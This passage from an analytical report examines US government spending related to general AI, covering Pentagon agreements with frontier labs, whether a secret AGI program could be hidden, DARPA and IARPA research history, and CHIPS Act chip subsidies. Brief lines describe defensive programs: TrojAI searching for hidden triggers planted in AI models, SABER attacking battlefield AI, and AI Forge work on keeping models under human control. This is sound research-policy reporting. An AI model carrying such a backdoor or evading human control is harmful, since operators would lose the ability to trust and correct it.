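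The most visible product is GenAI.mil, a website the Pentagon opened in December 2025, where its roughly three million soldiers and civilian staff can use commercial chatbots to summarize documents, draft reports or analyze images. The site began with Google's Gemini, and within about two months xAI and OpenAI agreed to add their models. It is unclear how much of this service the $200 million agreements paid for, because companies can also supply software to the Pentagon through other contracts.

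The Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic broke down in February 2026. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic insisted on keeping its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. Almost immediately, OpenAI announced an agreement to provide models for the Pentagon's classified networks. In March, a federal judge in California blocked the measures against Anthropic while its lawsuit continued, and the dispute moved to the appeals courts.

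The two sides were arguing over the permitted uses of an existing model, which the Pentagon could replace quickly because other companies sold something similar. The Pentagon behaved like a customer, which would be odd if it had a general model of its own.

### Buying access and paying to create

When the Pentagon pays for access to Gemini or ChatGPT, it gets a system that Google or OpenAI built for all its customers. The company decides what to train the next version to do, pays for the training in advance and usually keeps the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The Pentagon can negotiate over security, price and permitted uses. It may also pay to connect the model to military databases or adapt it to classified work.

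To commission a general model, the Pentagon would instead have to specify the abilities it wanted, provide or pay for months of computing, and set tests for the finished system. The contract would also settle who owns the model's weights, since the military would be unlikely to want a company to sell an expensive secret model to someone else.

A $200 million agreement, even if spent in full, was also too small to pay for a frontier model in 2025. At $80,000 for each installed chip, it would buy 2,500 chips, which could perform about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in three months. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, a leading 2023 model, took roughly that many. The chips could therefore in principle have repeated GPT-4's main training run, but buying them would have left no money for staff, data or electricity.

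Buying access can still indirectly help companies build more general systems. Military customers bring revenue, and a company may learn where its agents fail by working on their problems. A lab that learns to make an agent plan a long supply operation may use the same method to improve its commercial products. But the Pentagon would be paying for the supply plan, which would be just as useful if the company never improved its model again.

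The four-way test gives the following results for the main defense lines outside DARPA, whose research programs are a different case.

| Item | Sum and status | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Drone Dominance | $53.6 billion, requested for FY2027 | Applications, mostly vehicles, defenses and logistics |
| Sovereign AI Infrastructure | $46.0 billion, requested for FY2027 | Infrastructure |
| AI-Enabled Deterrence | $2.4 billion, requested for FY2027 | Unknown |
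| Pace Setting Projects | $0.5 billion, requested for FY2027 | Applications |
| Agreements with four frontier labs | Up to $200 million each, signed in 2025 | Applications, using general models |

The Pace Setting Projects would automate work in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. The Pentagon says publicly only that the money for AI-Enabled Deterrence will "accelerate disruptive capabilities", and it classifies everything else. At the same assumed price, $2.4 billion would buy 30,000 chips, so the money could fund a serious effort to train a model. It could also pay for cyberweapons or for software that helps submarines hide. The name suggests a military application, but the test is inconclusive.

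### Could an AGI program be secret?

A government that wanted AGI for military advantage would have good reason to hide the effort, and the United States has hidden large programs before. The F-117 stealth aircraft first flew in 1981, and the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1988. One would expect the public budget to have no AGI line whether or not a secret program exists.

The government does publish two totals for intelligence. The National Intelligence Program pays for agencies such as the CIA and for work that serves the whole government, while the Military Intelligence Program supports military operations. Congress appropriated $76.5 billion and $29.8 billion for them, respectively, in fiscal 2024, a total of $106.3 billion. For fiscal 2026, the President requested $81.9 billion and $33.6 billion, a total of $115.5 billion.

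Most of this money already has a use. A budget document that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed that the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the office that runs spy satellites received about two-thirds of the national program's money. Agencies cannot easily stop paying analysts or operating satellites to free up tens of billions of dollars.

The growth in the totals gives a rough idea of what a new program could cost without displacing existing work. The fiscal 2026 request was $9.2 billion higher than the 2024 appropriation. If the whole increase had gone to one AI project, with nothing for inflation or other programs, it could have bought about 115,000 chips, enough for a system slightly larger than Solstice.

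A hidden program could be bigger if officials cut other intelligence work, or if the Pentagon used classified weapons accounts outside the two intelligence programs. It would more likely be smaller, since agencies rarely spend all of a budget increase on one project. The published totals leave enough room for a secret program that could train a strong general model, so physical evidence matters more than budget figures in judging whether one exists.

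With cooling, a modern AI chip uses about 2 kilowatts of electricity, so 115,000 chips would need about 230 megawatts, as much as 190,000 average American homes. The NSA's data center in Utah, which the public knew about before it opened, was designed for 65 megawatts. A site using more than three times as much power would need new power lines or its own generators, and commercial satellites could photograph either. But companies are building many sites of this size, so a government one could pass for a commercial data center, particularly if a contractor owned it.

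**Chips.** Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes them. An order for 115,000 chips would be a small share of their yearly output, so outsiders might not notice it, especially if a cloud company placed the order. Nvidia, the server makers and the cloud company would know about it but might not know what the chips were for.

**Staff** would probably be the hardest part to hide. Relatively few people have trained a frontier model, most of them work for a handful of companies, and their colleagues would notice if dozens left without explanation. Many of the best researchers are not US citizens, which would usually prevent them from getting clearance. The government could train its own specialists, but that would take years and would probably leave its model behind the commercial ones.

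The easiest program to hide would be a secret contract with a frontier lab. The lab already has the chips, electricity and staff, so the contract might leave no physical trace. If anyone found it, it would be direct evidence of an AGI aim, but it might change little about the lab's work, because these companies already train general models for their own reasons. A small team studying new learning methods would be almost as hard to detect, and it could matter a great deal if it found a much cheaper way to build AGI.

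The government's public actions make it less likely that it has a large secret AI program. In February 2026 the Pentagon turned to OpenAI when it fell out with Anthropic, which it would have had less need to do if it had its own frontier model. In April it asked Congress for $46 billion because its computing was scattered and inefficient, and it would have had a weaker case for that request if it already had a huge computing center. Congress has also ordered a Pentagon committee to estimate what advanced AI would require in money, staff and infrastructure. A secret program could still exist if the officials running it allowed all of this to go ahead as cover, or if most of the people involved didn't know about it.

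## Have DARPA and the intelligence agencies funded research toward general machine intelligence?

From 1983 to 1993, DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing, a program to build machines that could see, understand speech and reason. It is the closest federal precedent for an AGI project. DARPA still funds research on learning and reasoning, but most of its recent AI programs aim to make AI more reliable or adapt it for military use.

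### Strategic Computing, 1983–1993

The founding plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised computers that would have "human-like" abilities to plan and reason, and would use vision and speech to interact with people and their surroundings. Its goal was narrower than AGI because it did not include a machine that could do most human work, but it was still far broader than anything computers could do at the time.

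The plan arranged the work as a pyramid, with shared tools and better chips at the base. The next layer was fast computers that split a task among many processors, followed by AI functions such as vision, speech and "expert systems", with military uses at the top. An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as rules, such as "if oil pressure is falling and the engine is hot, suspect a leak". The most general part of the program was DARPA's goal of an expert system that could reason with any set of rules, from engine repair to naval tactics.

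Three military projects would put the technology to use. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), the main history of the program, describes how they turned out. *Computer technology*, a review of that history in Issues in Science and Technology, matches each project to one of the services.

| Project | Service | Intended ability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | Find its own way using machine vision | Canceled, though Carnegie Mellon University kept developing its own research vehicles |
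| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | Advise a pilot in flight | Canceled after producing some useful parts |
| Battle Management | Navy | Help commanders to analyze a situation and plan | Two working expert systems |

The three projects were more prominent in the sales pitch than in the early budget. For fiscal 1984 to 1986, the plan allots them $48 million of $295 million, or 16%. It allots 54% to the "technology base" of AI, computers and chips, and 27% to infrastructure.

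This mismatch came from a disagreement between two officials. Robert Kahn, who conceived the program, thought research too unpredictable to promise particular products. His boss, DARPA director Robert Cooper, believed that Congress and the military would not fund the program without such promises. According to the Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, Cooper won support for the program largely because he was willing to name applications. A military label on a DARPA program is therefore weak evidence that its managers want only a military product.

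DARPA planned to spend about $600 million in the first five years. The final total of $1,000,417,775.68 comes from two documents that Roland obtained through a freedom-of-information request. The documents do not state whether it represents obligations or payments. At today's prices, the total would be between $2.5 billion and $3 billion.

Speech recognition went well, but vision and expert systems did not. By the fall of 1989, a system called Sphinx could recognize a thousand words from any speaker with 94% accuracy, at close to normal speaking speed. Programmers could write an expert system for one job, but nobody produced a generic one, and vision software could not reliably turn millions of data points into a coherent picture.

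Budget cuts in 1986 and 1987 and repeated changes in the program's leadership made this worse. Roland and Shiman count at least eight attempts to impose a management scheme, none of which lasted long. The parallel computers kept getting faster, but most AI programs of the time worked through a problem one step at a time and could not easily use thousands of processors at once. Stephen Squires, who ran the computer side, came to treat speed as a goal in itself. DARPA shifted its attention to "high performance computing" for scientific problems and closed the Strategic Computing account on June 30, 1993.

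Roland and Shiman conclude that managers can coordinate a huge project such as the Apollo spacecraft when its parts exist or are within reach. Strategic Computing depended on parts that nobody had invented. *ARPA and SCI*, a later review of their book, similarly suggests that many of the goals were premature. DARPA sought machine intelligence but got faster computers, so a program's results can be a poor guide to its sponsors' aims.

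The program meets only some of the conditions set earlier for evidence of an AGI aim. It had large funding for the period and an unusually broad goal, but its demonstrations tested AI on driving, flying and naval planning rather than on most kinds of cognitive work.

### AI Next and the "third wave"

In September 2018, DARPA announced a campaign called AI Next. DARPA's director, Steven Walker, spoke of machines acquiring "human-like communication and reasoning capabilities" and adapting to new situations, as Defense One's *DARPA kicks off $2B AI initiative* (2018) reported.

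DARPA (2018) described three waves of AI: the rule-based systems of earlier decades, programs that learned statistical patterns from data, and programs that would reason about context. A second-wave program might learn to recognize stretchers from thousands of photographs. A third-wave program that saw two people hurrying away from an explosion, carrying someone on a door, would realize that they were using the door as a stretcher.

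DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* describes the announced $2 billion as an investment in both new and existing programs, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence* reports that the five-year plan included all of the agency's AI investments. The total averages about $400 million a year. Mobility Engineering's *DARPA Invests Big in Its AI Portfolio* counts more than 20 programs, so the average program would have received at most about $100 million over the five years.

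Some of that work had little to do with human-like reasoning. The University of Houston's *AI Next* lists efforts to vet people for security clearances within a week and to approve software for use within a day. Two programs from the period were much closer to research on general intelligence.

**Lifelong Learning Machines** was a program DARPA started in 2017 to address "catastrophic forgetting", in which a neural network that learns a second task often loses the first because training changes the same internal numbers that stored the earlier skill. DARPA wanted systems that would keep learning while in use and apply what they had already learned to new tasks. Research teams tested their systems in simulations that included driving, flying drones, searching a house and playing the strategy game StarCraft II. Evaluators measured whether a system kept its old skills, whether those skills helped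 with later tasks, and how much practice it needed compared with a system trained on one task alone.

These measures test a general ability and would make sense in an AGI program. But each team worked mainly in its own simulated world, so the tests did not require one system to drive, fly and search. The program also left the wider problem unsolved, since GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory years later.

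The **Machine Common Sense** program, announced in 2018, had two parts. In the first, researchers built systems that learned about objects, places and other agents from experience, and compared them with infants up to 18 months old. Babies look longer at impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. The AI systems watched similar scenes and judged how plausible they were. In other tests, they searched a simulated room for an object. Systems in the second part used text and images from the web to answer everyday questions, such as whether a full glass will spill if someone tips it.

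Researchers applied some of the infant-inspired work to robots. A group at the University of California, Berkeley, developed a four-legged robot that adjusted its gait within moments when the ground or its load changed. Large language models soon overtook most purpose-built systems at answering everyday questions. These models belong to the second wave, and companies improved them mainly by adding data and computing power. DARPA had identified a real weakness in AI, but much of the progress came from a method it had expected to fall short.

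In 2023, DARPA started AI Forward, an initiative to work out what research trustworthy AI would require. By then, companies were spending far more on general-purpose models than DARPA was.

### What DARPA's budget shows now

DARPA has no budget line for AI. The Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget Exhibit R-1* (2026) lists the following amounts, in millions of dollars. The reconciliation column shows how the Pentagon plans to use money from the 2025 law.

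| | FY2025 actual | FY2026 enacted in regular appropriations | FY2026 from reconciliation | FY2027 request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of DARPA | 4,409 | 4,322 | 467 | 5,039 |
| Basic research | 366 | 345 | 13 | 388 |
| Advanced Enabling Technologies | – | 317 | 20 | 331 |

The last two rows include AI research, but neither is a total for AI. DARPA now funds all its basic research through one budget line, and the largest part covers mathematics and computer science, according to HigherGov's *Emerging Opportunities*. That part funds work on AI assurance, AI-driven mathematics and "scalable AI reasoning", as well as translating old software into safer programming languages. The rest of the line goes to microchips, materials and medicine. The other row combines AI with electronics, quantum science and cyber technology, according to HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies*.

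A change in the structure of DARPA's budget has made AI harder to trace. Through fiscal 2025, the budget had lines named after research fields, such as Information and Communications Technology, which received $353 million that year. From fiscal 2026, most of DARPA's applied research falls under headings such as "Warfighting Performance" and "Access and Awareness". An AI project can therefore appear under a military purpose even if its method is general-purpose.

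The best public estimate of DARPA's spending on AI research is still the figure it reports to NITRD, which is $324 million for fiscal 2025, or about 7% of its budget. DARPA could not compete with today's frontier labs even if it spent all of that money on chips, though it would not need to if it were looking for a new method.

### Mathematics, reliability and tactics

DARPA's current work on mathematics comes closest to general capability. Its Exponentiating Mathematics program, or expMath, aims to create an AI "co-author" for mathematicians. The system should break a difficult theorem into smaller claims, translate them into a language that lets a computer check each step, and reuse proven claims in later proofs. DARPA's test is whether such systems can do mathematics at a professional level. This kind of reasoning could help an AI system in many fields, but a system could pass the test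 without being able to write a contract or read an X-ray.

In a related program, *Mathematics of Boosting Agentic Communication (MATHBAC)*, DARPA asks researchers for the mathematics needed to enable and understand scientific discovery by groups of autonomous AI agents. Suppose one agent proposes a new alloy, another simulates it and a third looks for errors. They will waste effort if they exchange too much information, and may repeat each other's mistakes if they exchange too little. A theory of what agents should tell each other could improve almost any team of agents, including one at a frontier lab, so MATHBAC is the strongest current evidence that DARPA funds general methods.

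The largest group of recent programs deals with reliability. In June 2026, DARPA and the National Science Foundation announced a joint program to fund university research on AI for national security. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) explains that many important problems remain underexplored because they have no immediate commercial use. Officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies worked with frontier labs to write 15 research challenges in three areas: making models' behavior understandable to their operators, keeping models under human control, and protecting them from attack. The program will revise the challenges every six months.

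In these challenges, researchers work on explaining and controlling powerful models, not on making them more general. DARPA also expects the most capable models to come from elsewhere. The plan is to combine the work of university researchers with "frontier-scale compute, models, and expertise". One aim is to prepare for human control of "future, more capable AI systems", which suggests that officials take further progress seriously but do not plan to produce it themselves.

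Other recent documents have the same emphasis. DARPA's *Information Processing Techniques Office Office-Wide* (2026) invites proposals to an office that shares its name with the one from which Kahn launched Strategic Computing. Its AI goals are lower energy use, trustworthy AI for troops in the field, and less risk that machines act against human interests. A second office, the Information Innovation Office, lists "transformative AI" as a priority. Klein (2026) explains in *DARPA's New BAA Offers Up to $5M for AI and Cybersecurity Breakthroughs* that the office means AI that is trustworthy, explainable and able to work competently with people. AI forecasters often use the phrase for systems that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution. The office's awards range from $500,000 to $5 million, far too little to train a frontier model.

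Some programs have a clear military purpose. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) tests battlefield AI for weaknesses by attacking it as an enemy would. DISCORD, which DARPA describes as a "tactics engine", would combine live sensor data with simulations to offer commanders several strategies and revise them as a battle changed. It is part of one of the Pace-Setting Projects in the Pentagon's AI plans.

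DARPA's *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026) is harder to classify. According to Granted AI, it is meant to produce theory and algorithms that let AI systems coordinate without a central controller. Drones that have lost contact with headquarters could use such methods, but so could delivery robots or a company's software agents.

### The intelligence agencies

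IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, does not publish budgets for individual programs. Its clearest step toward general intelligence was Machine Intelligence from Cortical Networks (MICrONS), which began in 2016 and cost about $100 million. People can often learn to recognize a new object from one or two examples, while neural networks at the time usually needed many more. IARPA hoped that a detailed map of brain tissue would reveal how animals learn so efficiently and that researchers could copy the method in software.

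The teams recorded activity in a cubic millimeter of a mouse's visual cortex, then cut the tissue into thousands of thin slices and traced the connections between its cells. In 2025 they published the finished map, which contains about half a billion connections. It was a major result for neuroscience but has had much less effect on AI so far, because the leading language models rely on methods that other researchers developed without the map.

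MICrONS was basic research on a general ability, but its tests concerned vision, and a map of mouse cortex was far from a system that could do most human work. Later IARPA programs are more practical. TrojAI looks for hidden triggers in AI models, such as a sticker that makes a vision system misread a stop sign. BENGAL studies the weaknesses of large language models, including false statements and leaks of sensitive information. REASON develops software to help analysts find missing evidence and flaws in their draft reports. An intelligence agency could use all three with commercial models.

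### Seeding general methods or filling gaps?

The four-way test puts the main programs in the following categories.

| Program | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing | General capability in its AI research, with large shares for infrastructure and applications |
| Lifelong Learning Machines, Machine Common Sense | Parts of general capability |
| MICrONS | Basic research on one part of general capability |
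| expMath, MATHBAC | Applications in mathematics and science, with some general capability |
| AI Forge, SABER, TrojAI, BENGAL | Measurement and oversight |
| DISCORD, REASON | Applications |

On one reading of this record, DARPA funds early work on general methods without calling it AGI research. The agency has reason to avoid the term, since Cooper found that the way to get a broad research program funded was to promise useful products. In 2003, DARPA began paying for CALO, an office assistant that would learn from its user, reason and take instructions. SRI International, the research institute that led the project, later created the company behind Siri, which Apple bought in 2010. Early work is also cheap, and a few million dollars for the right idea about memory or planning could matter more to AGI than a large computer. Companies would then pay to scale up the idea.

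The other reading is that DARPA funds work on reliability and military suitability that companies neglect. A company can sell a chatbot that makes occasional mistakes, but an officer using AI to identify targets needs to know when it will fail. Companies also have less reason to design models for a vehicle with little power and no internet connection. This is AI Forge's stated purpose, and NITRD's description of federal AI research as a complement to industry supports the same reading.

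The second reading fits the current programs better. The fiscal 2026 request would have cut DARPA's core AI research by a quarter, and the newest programs concentrate on control, security and battlefield use. If DARPA were quietly building up general methods, funding for learning and reasoning would probably grow, and some program would probably test whether a single system could combine the results. The cut is only modest evidence, because older programs may simply have ended and NITRD's categories miss some AI work.

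The first reading fits the years from 1983 to 2018 much better. DARPA twice promised human-like reasoning and funded research on several abilities that a general system would need. Its emphasis changed as companies took over the development of general-purpose models. Officials may have stopped wanting general AI, but it is at least as likely that they saw no need to pay for it.

The two kinds of research also overlap. An AI agent that makes one serious error in every hundred steps cannot finish a thousand-step task without help. If DARPA finds a way to make such agents dependable for military use, the same method could let commercial agents take on longer and more varied work.

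## How much chip and data center support serves AI?

Congress has given far more money to chip factories than to any AI research program, and AI companies depend on the chips that the newest factories make. The Commerce Department had awarded $30.9 billion in factory grants by July 2025, and a reasonable estimate of AI's share is $7 billion to $13 billion. Tax breaks, federal land and energy loans also help companies build data centers, but most of this support goes to other industries too, and little of it appears in appropriations bills.

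### The CHIPS Act

The CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022, provided $39 billion to help companies build chip plants in the United States and $11 billion for chip research. The Commerce Department runs both programs. The act also created a tax credit worth 25% of what a company invests in a chip plant, which the 2025 reconciliation law raised to 35%. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) explains that companies can claim the credit only for plants they start building before the end of 2026.

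The $39 billion includes up to $6 billion to cover the cost of loans and loan guarantees. Another $3.5 billion is for Secure Enclave, a program that supplies advanced chips to the Pentagon and intelligence agencies. GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025) counts 40 projects at 19 companies, with $30.9 billion in grants and $5.5 billion in loans. The median award covers about 14% of a project's expected cost, and Commerce normally pays it out as the company reaches agreed milestones.

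AI accelerators are chips used to train and run large models. An accelerator's processor does the calculations and is "leading-edge", meaning it is made by the most advanced methods. High-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips, supplies the processor with data. Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory closely enough to exchange data very quickly. A country needs all three to make its own accelerators. In October 2025, TSMC was making Nvidia's Blackwell processors in Arizona but still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging.

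The table shows GAO's award figures as of July 2025, in millions of dollars.

| Company | Grants | Loans | What the money supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 7,865 | – | Leading-edge processors in Arizona, Ohio and Oregon; $500 million for advanced packaging in New Mexico |
| TSMC | 6,565 | 5,000 | Leading-edge processors in Arizona |
| Micron | 6,440 | – | Advanced memory in Idaho and New York; $275 million for older types of memory in Virginia, used in cars and industry |
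| Samsung | 4,745 | – | Leading-edge processors in Taylor, Texas; $400 million for aerospace, defense and car chips in Austin |
| Texas Instruments | 1,610 | – | Older types of chips in Texas and Utah |
| GlobalFoundries | 1,587 | – | Chips for cars, communications and defense |
| SK hynix | 458 | 500 | Packaging of high-bandwidth memory in Indiana |
| Amkor | 407 | – | Advanced packaging in Arizona |
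| BAE Systems | 36 | – | Chips for military programs, including the F-35 fighter |
| Ten others | 1,226 | – | Mostly materials, equipment and specialized chips |

The descriptions draw partly on *The CHIPS Program Office Vision for Success* from NIST, the Commerce agency that manages the awards. NIST's online list, *CHIPS Program Office Awards*, lists $4.745 billion for each of Samsung's sites in Taylor and Austin, but that is the company's total for both.

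### How much of the factory money is for AI?

The lowest defensible figure counts only the two projects that GAO describes as serving AI, SK hynix's memory plant and Amkor's packaging plant. Their grants come to $865 million, about 3% of the total. This is clearly too low, because neither plant could contribute to an accelerator without a processor.

The highest figure, $25.8 billion or 83% of the total, includes everything that went to Intel, TSMC, Micron, Samsung, SK hynix and Amkor, except the Virginia and Austin projects. It is too high because leading-edge factories also make processors for phones, laptops and ordinary servers, and most memory chips are not used for AI.

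For the estimate of $7 billion to $13 billion, assume that all of SK hynix's and Amkor's grants serve AI, along with between a quarter and a half of the remaining $24.9 billion:

- low: $0.87 billion + 25% × $24.9 billion ≈ $7.1 billion
- high: $0.87 billion + 50% × $24.9 billion ≈ $13.3 billion

The shares are assumptions, and the real ones will depend on customers' orders. The Congressional Research Service notes that TSMC moved up production at its second Arizona factory from 2028 to 2027, which an executive attributed to demand for AI. If that demand lasts, the AI share could exceed one-half. The share could also be lower than assumed, because Intel has the largest award but sells few of the accelerators that frontier labs use. Leaving Intel out would lower the estimate to between $5.1 billion and $9.4 billion.

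These are awards, and the government has paid out much less. According to GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (2026), companies had received $13.1 billion by April 2026. Intel received 60% of that.

The newest factory awards have little to do with AI. Between August 2025 and mid-July 2026, the Commerce Department granted $765 million to five companies for magnets, critical minerals and power semiconductors (chips that control electric current in products such as cars). The largest recipient, USA Rare Earth, also received a $1.3 billion loan.

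### Intel's grant becomes a shareholding

In August 2025, the Trump administration converted Intel's federal support into shares. Fortune (2025) reported that the government received 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each, when the market price was $24.80. The government paid about $8.9 billion for them, using $5.7 billion in factory grants it had not yet paid out and $3.2 billion from the Secure Enclave program. Some reports put the total at $11.1 billion because they include $2.2 billion that Intel had already received.

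The deal added nothing to federal spending on chips because Congress had already provided the money, though Intel described it as an investment in American technology and manufacturing. It did change what the government got in return. Intel gave the government 9.9% of its shares, and Commerce removed the construction milestones that Intel had not yet met. Commerce then treated all six Intel projects as complete because the company had already spent enough on eligible costs, even though the Ohio factory is not due to open until 2030.

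A government that mainly wanted more AI chips would have had reason to keep those milestones. The new terms instead protect Intel as a manufacturer. If Intel's stake in its chipmaking business falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share. Intel's chief financial officer said this term was meant to discourage the company from selling the business.

The shares have since become worth much more than the grants, but their value has swung widely. *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts it at about $61 billion in late June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. Neither figure measures federal support for AI, since a rise in the share price does not build factories and the government cannot spend the gain until it sells the shares.

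The deal may not survive in its present form. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) reports that an Intel shareholder, Richard Paisner, is suing the company's board and the Commerce Department. Stan's *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (2026) reports that court documents suggest Commerce pressed Intel to accept, and that a judge will hear the case on December 10.

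### Natcast and the research money

The $11 billion research program has changed even more. The Biden administration awarded $7.4 billion to Natcast, a nonprofit, to run a national center where companies and universities could develop and test new chips. Commerce canceled the award in August 2025. After consulting the Justice Department, it argued that the Biden administration had broken federal law in setting up Natcast. Natcast laid off its whole staff the next month.

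Commerce also ended a $285 million institute for digital models of chip factories and one of three $100 million packaging projects, which brought the canceled awards to $7.8 billion. It left the status of the other two packaging projects unresolved, although advanced packaging is one of the main things the United States lacks for making accelerators. By mid-2026, the department had spent only $507 million of the $11 billion.

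GAO did not rule on whether Natcast was legal. It criticized Commerce for dismantling the program without a detailed plan for meeting the law's requirements, and calculated that the change meant losing at least two years of planning and spending $64 million on closing expenses. Commerce now intends to run the center itself and has agreed to write a plan, as GAO recommended.

Commerce has offered much of the freed money directly to companies, usually in exchange for shares. It announced the following between late 2025 and July 2026.

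| Purpose | Sum | Status at announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computing, nine companies | About $2 billion | Letters of intent |
| Components for AI and other advanced computing, seven companies | $874 million | Letters of intent |
| AI software to find new materials for chipmaking (SandboxAQ) | $500 million | Award |
| Power semiconductors for harsh environments (I-Pulse) | $250 million | Award |
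| A new light source for printing chips (xLight) | $150 million | Award |

Cytera (2026) argues in *US Chips Policy Gains In Intelligence* that policy is shifting from subsidizing factories to strengthening the whole system of AI computing. The $874 million supports this view, since it includes up to $300 million for GlobalFoundries to connect AI processors with light instead of electrical signals, and up to $245 million for Kepler to develop a new type of AI memory (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*). Large models often run slowly because processors wait for data, so both projects could make them faster and cheaper to run.

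But AI computing accounts for only 23% of the $3.8 billion in the table, while quantum computing accounts for 53%. The pattern continued in the fall. *US finalizes US$775 million in CHIPS quantum awards, with equity attached* (Hsiao, 2026) describes five final awards in September, and *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (Evertiq, 2026) covers October awards for power semiconductors and materials. The money shows an interest in several advanced industries, including AI.

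### Science money that Congress promised but did not provide

The CHIPS and Science Act appropriated the $50 billion for chips, so the Commerce Department could count on that money. For most of its science programs, the Act only authorized future spending.

The act authorized about $81 billion for the National Science Foundation over fiscal 2023 to 2027. The foundation's target for 2026 was $17.8 billion, but Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, or 49% of that. The target for 2027 is $18.9 billion, but the White House requested about $4.0 billion. Other programs also fell short. The act authorized $10 billion over five years for regional technology hubs, and the National Governors Association's *CHIPS AND SCIENCE ACT* lists $500 million for them in the 2023 spending law.

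NSF funds basic research on learning and reasoning, which could matter more to AGI than another chip plant. Congress planned to double the agency's budget and then kept it roughly flat. Lawmakers may have wanted the larger sum but been constrained by the general spending limits they agreed to in 2023. Still, they did not put basic research ahead of other programs when money was short.

### Tax breaks for chips, servers and research

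A tax credit can be worth more to a company than a grant. TSMC originally planned to invest $65 billion in its three Arizona factories. If all of that qualified for the chip tax credit, the company would receive $16 billion at the 25% rate or $23 billion at the 35% rate, compared with $6.6 billion in grants. The actual credit will be smaller because land and some buildings do not qualify.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2022 that the credit would cost about $24 billion over ten years. The cost is likely to be much higher now that Congress has raised the rate and companies plan to build more. If AI's share of the credit is the same as its share of the grants, $6 billion to $10 billion of the original estimate would support AI.

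The 2025 reconciliation law also let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment from their taxable income in the year they start using it. The rule covers tractors and delivery vans as well as AI servers. Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that the rule would cost about $363 billion over ten years, but did not estimate how much of that would go to AI.

Suppose a profitable company buys $1 billion of AI servers. Under the ordinary rules, it would deduct 20% of the price in the first year and the rest over the next five. At the 21% corporate tax rate, that saves $42 million in the first year. Deducting the full price in the first year saves $210 million that year and nothing later. The total saving is the same, so the company benefits only by getting $168 million sooner. If it discounts future savings at 7% a year, this is worth about $23 million, or 2.3% of the price.

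The largest cloud companies spend several hundred billion dollars a year, much of it on data centers. If $300 billion of one year's purchases qualified, the companies would postpone about $50 billion in taxes and gain about $7 billion in lasting value. The postponed taxes matter for this year's federal deficit, but the $7 billion is a better measure of the subsidy. It probably overstates how much the rule adds to AI computing, since most of these companies would have bought the servers anyway.

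Congress also restored an immediate deduction for research done in the United States, at an estimated cost of $141 billion over ten years. From 2022, companies had to deduct this research spending over five years. The restored deduction covers software development, so an AI company can immediately deduct its researchers' salaries. A drug company with steady profits can use the deduction right away, but a frontier lab that loses money has no taxable income to reduce and gains little until it becomes profitable.

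These deductions reveal little about official views of AI, because Congress gave them to almost every industry.

### Federal land and energy loans

The leasing of federal land is tied more directly to AI. In January 2025, President Biden ordered the Pentagon and the Energy Department to find sites that companies could lease for "frontier AI data centers". The order defined these as centers able to develop models that roughly matched or surpassed the best of the time. This definition comes closer to general capability than anything in the CHIPS Act, because it depends on what the models can do. But the companies were to pay for construction.

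President Trump revoked the order in July 2025 and issued a broader one. The new order covers data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power for AI work, along with related power lines and chip plants, and directs agencies to speed up permits. It does not require the models to be close to the frontier. The Energy Department selected four sites that month: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

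There is no official estimate of what this access is worth. If a company pays market rent, the land is not subsidized, and the Treasury may make money. The company still benefits if it gets permits or a power connection a year earlier than it would elsewhere.

The Energy Department also lends to power companies. In November 2025, it announced a $1 billion loan to help Constellation Energy restart a nuclear reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Microsoft had already agreed to buy the plant's electricity for 20 years to match its data centers' use, so the whole loan can reasonably be counted as data center support, though not all of the data centers' work is AI. In October 2025, the department guaranteed a $1.6 billion loan to American Electric Power for rebuilding about 5,000 miles of power lines in five states. Data centers are one reason for the project, but homes and factories will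 also use the lines.

A loan costs the government much less than the amount lent, because the borrower is supposed to repay it. The government's expected cost comes from possible defaults and from charging less interest than the risk would justify. If that cost is 5% of the Constellation loan, the subsidy is $50 million.

### What was the government trying to buy?

Congress passed the CHIPS Act about four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Supporters mainly argued that the country made too few of its own chips. The US share of world production capacity had fallen from 37% in 1990 to 10% in 2022, a shortage had disrupted several industries during the pandemic, and weapons relied on foreign chip suppliers. AI was also part of their case. The Congressional Research Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2023) describes chips as building blocks for AI, autonomous systems and quantum computing.

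The factories are infrastructure under the four-way test. Their products can serve many purposes, as a large federal computer can, but the government controls the factories far less. TSMC can sell processors to a frontier lab one month and a phone company the next.

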